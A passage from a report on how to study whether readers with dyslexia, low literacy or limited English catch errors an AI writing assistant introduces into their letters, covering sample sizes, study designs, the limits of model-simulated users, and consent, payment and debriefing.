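For 20 letters per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Each group then needs about 640 judgements, or 32 people.

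| Letters per person | People per group | Judgements per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 310 |
| 10 | 42 | 420 |
| 20 | 32 | 640 |
| 40 | 27 | 1,080 |

For slow readers, ten letters each may be the better plan. It takes ten more people per group but halves each person's work and cuts the total reading by about a third. At this correlation, each group would need 22 people even if each person read an unlimited number of letters.

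The correlation is a guess until somebody runs a pilot, and it could well be higher in a group whose reading skills vary widely. At 0.2, the number of people needed rises from 32 to 53. At 0.1, a study with groups the size of Ki's, with 18 people making 20 decisions each, would detect a 12-point difference only about 56% of the time.

Analyzing faulty letters separately requires even more people. If each person sees five of them, showing that an aid raises the catch rate from 50% to 60% takes about 108 people per group. Letters also vary, so a result from 20 letters may depend on which 20 the researchers chose. The museum study's analysis accounted for differences between people and between messages. Recchia and colleagues planned something similar, but some of their fuller statistical models failed to produce a stable answer, and they also reported simpler ones. Researchers with small groups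 should choose a fallback analysis before they see the data.

### Comparing the designs

No single design covers everything a developer needs to know.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | What share of known errors users catch, and whether an aid helps | How often the assistant makes such errors |
| Human revisions as a baseline | Whether the assistant changes meaning more than a human editor does | Whether users notice |
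| Paired conversations | Whether the assistant treats otherwise identical requests differently | What real users do with the answers |
| Field studies | What people do with their own letters over time | How many errors everyone missed |
| Simulated users | Faults that appear in many cheap test conversations | Whether real users behave the same way |

A human baseline matters because human editors also change what people meant. The comparison is fair only if both editors get the same draft and instruction. A literacy tutor and the assistant could each correct a copy of the tenant's letter, and skilled readers could check both versions against her recording. Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment on money and happiness is a useful model for comparing writing with and without AI. They randomly assigned people to the two conditions, saved every exchange with the assistant, and gave participants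 questionnaires before and after.

Paired conversations differ in only one feature of the user, which makes it clear what caused a difference in the responses, provided the feature is realistic. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies were caricatures and may have exaggerated the effect. A better pair would be a real draft by someone with dyslexia and the same draft with its spelling corrected.

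Field studies are the most realistic evaluations. *When Scaffolding Breaks* (2025) followed 13- and 14-year-olds learning English at a South Korean school as they used an AI writing tool in class for six weeks. A study that long can show whether people stop checking once the novelty wears off, which an hour in a laboratory can't. Skilled readers would still have to audit a sample of the texts to find errors that everyone missed.

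Realism also depends on whom researchers exclude. The museum study dropped 65 of its 517 participants because they hadn't finished or had taken part with someone else, such as a relative. That makes sense when measuring individual judgement, but many people with reading difficulties check a letter by showing it to a relative. A study that removes those cases would overstate their risk at home. Researchers could record each participant's unaided decision first, then let them ask the person they usually ask.

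### Can a model play the user?

A language model standing in for these users would have to imitate how they read as well as how they write, and current models seem to be much worse at imitating how they read. Developers may still be tempted to use one because recruiting these users is slow.

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged about 8 to 11 who had taken reading tests. They told six models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might not always be right. The real pupils got 69% of answers right, while the models got between 96% and 98.5%. More capable models tended to be worse at imitating the children. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the children's than any of the models did.

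Balog and Bakken narrowed the gap by limiting how many statements the model could keep from a text and making it answer from those alone. This plausibly imitates a child with limited working memory. It would not reproduce the error of a tenant who misreads "on" as "before", because she makes that error while reading, before she has to remember anything. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model can imitate an adult with dyslexia checking an edited letter.

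*LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (Panda, 2026) suggests that models have difficulty imitating people who struggle to read charts because such people rarely write about it in the kind of text models learn from. A model therefore has little to copy, and its mistakes may be too coherent to resemble theirs. Panda advises against using simulated readers to assess accessibility. The argument probably applies even more strongly to low literacy, since people who struggle to write produce less text of any kind.

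Models imitate writing better, but unevenly. *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that models could reproduce some habits of English learners from seven language backgrounds, such as the trouble with tenses common among Japanese, Korean and Mandarin speakers. For *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), a model spelled English as a Polish beginner might hear it ("Translejt de following lajn"). The same researchers also generated simplified phrasing, but had to discard implausible examples by hand.

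In *SWIM* (2026), a Claude model asked to write weak student essays roughly matched the overall rate of grammatical errors in real ones, but mostly by adding too many spelling and capitalisation mistakes to overly simple sentences. Models trained on the task got the sentence structure right but made too few errors. An assistant tested on either kind of essay could look better or worse than it would with real drafts. *StudentSim* (2026) starts from better material, about 1.18 million essays by real learners of English, and gives the model a record of each learner's past errors, such as 37 spelling errors and 17 article errors.

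Simulated users also behave too well in conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues scored 31 of them from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled real people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave all their information at once and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. Most of the tenant's trouble comes from giving incomplete information and not noticing mistakes, so a simulation with these faults would leave out much of what the developer needs to test.

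Simulated users match some groups of real users less well than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared a shopping agent's success rate with people in four countries to its success rate with simulated users. On average across levels of difficulty, the two rates differed by 11.7 points for Americans who spoke Standard American English and by 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Changing only the model that simulated the customer could shift the agent's success rate by nearly nine points. All the participants described themselves as at least proficient in English, so the study did not measure the gap for people who are less proficient.

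Invented users can also mislead designers. *Persona-L has Entered the Chat* (2024) warns that model-written profiles may oversimplify and stereotype people with complex needs when the training data include little about them. Even *Persona Generators* (2026), which presents a method for producing varied simulated people, says they should complement human participants, not replace them.

Simulations are still useful. A developer can run thousands of artificial drafts through an assistant to find dates it changes, and fix those faults before asking people to spend an afternoon reading. To estimate how many errors would get past users, a simple program is probably better than a model playing a user. If people like the tenant catch 30% of changed dates in a planted-error study, the program can let a random 70% through.

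### Consent, payment and debriefing

A study of people who have difficulty reading can't rely on a four-page consent form. A researcher should explain the study aloud, in the participant's first language if necessary, and ask her to say in her own words what will happen and how she can stop. A short written or recorded version lets her go over it later with someone she trusts. In its pilot, *Beyond Simplification* told participants that they were testing the usability of reading material, and that the study was not a diagnosis, treatment or educational assessment. This may be especially important to people with bad memories of school tests.

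Children need a parent's permission to take part in a study and must also agree themselves. Balog and Bakken obtained both. At the South Korean school, 133 of 157 pupils agreed to take part with their parents' consent. The others could use the same tool, but the researchers discarded their data. Adults with low literacy can decide for themselves, without a relative's permission, once they understand what the study involves.

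Planted errors make consent harder, because participants who know exactly what to look for won't behave as they do at home. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone that some letters contain mistakes, and that the researchers will point them out at the end. Recchia's participants likewise knew that the model was usually but not always right. The warning will make people somewhat more careful, so the study may underestimate how much they miss in ordinary use.

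Researchers should pay participants by the hour. Ki and colleagues paid $5 for a task that took a median of 15 minutes, or $20 an hour. At the same fee, someone who reads slowly and takes 40 minutes would earn $7.50 an hour. They also paid a $2 bonus to people who got more than 70% of decisions right. In a study of reading difficulties, the participants who had the most trouble would be the least likely to earn this bonus. It may also do little to improve accuracy, since Recchia and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy from telling people about a possible £6 bonus.

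At the museum, debriefing was optional for visitors. When a study plants errors in letters about rent or medicine, debriefing should be part of the paid session. The researcher should go through each error aloud, give the correct version and explain that the researchers planted it. Otherwise a participant might go home believing a wrong dose, or blaming herself for missing an error that was designed to be hard to spot.

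Researchers should never plant errors in a letter that a user intends to send. If they audit a user's real letters and find that the assistant has introduced an error, such as a changed day, they should record the user's decision about the letter and then point out the error before the letter is posted. A field study therefore can't follow the most serious errors to their real consequences, which is a good reason to run a simulation in which someone plays the recipient, such as a landlord.

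People with dyslexia, low literacy or weak English should also help design the study, as paid advisers, before the researchers decide what to measure. The museum researchers ran pilots in which people of different ages thought aloud as they worked, which is a good way to find confusing instructions. Advisers could also grade the planted errors by how serious they are. For example, a tenant who has had trouble with a landlord may know that the wrong day is a nuisance but that a sentence admitting to damage could cost her the deposit.
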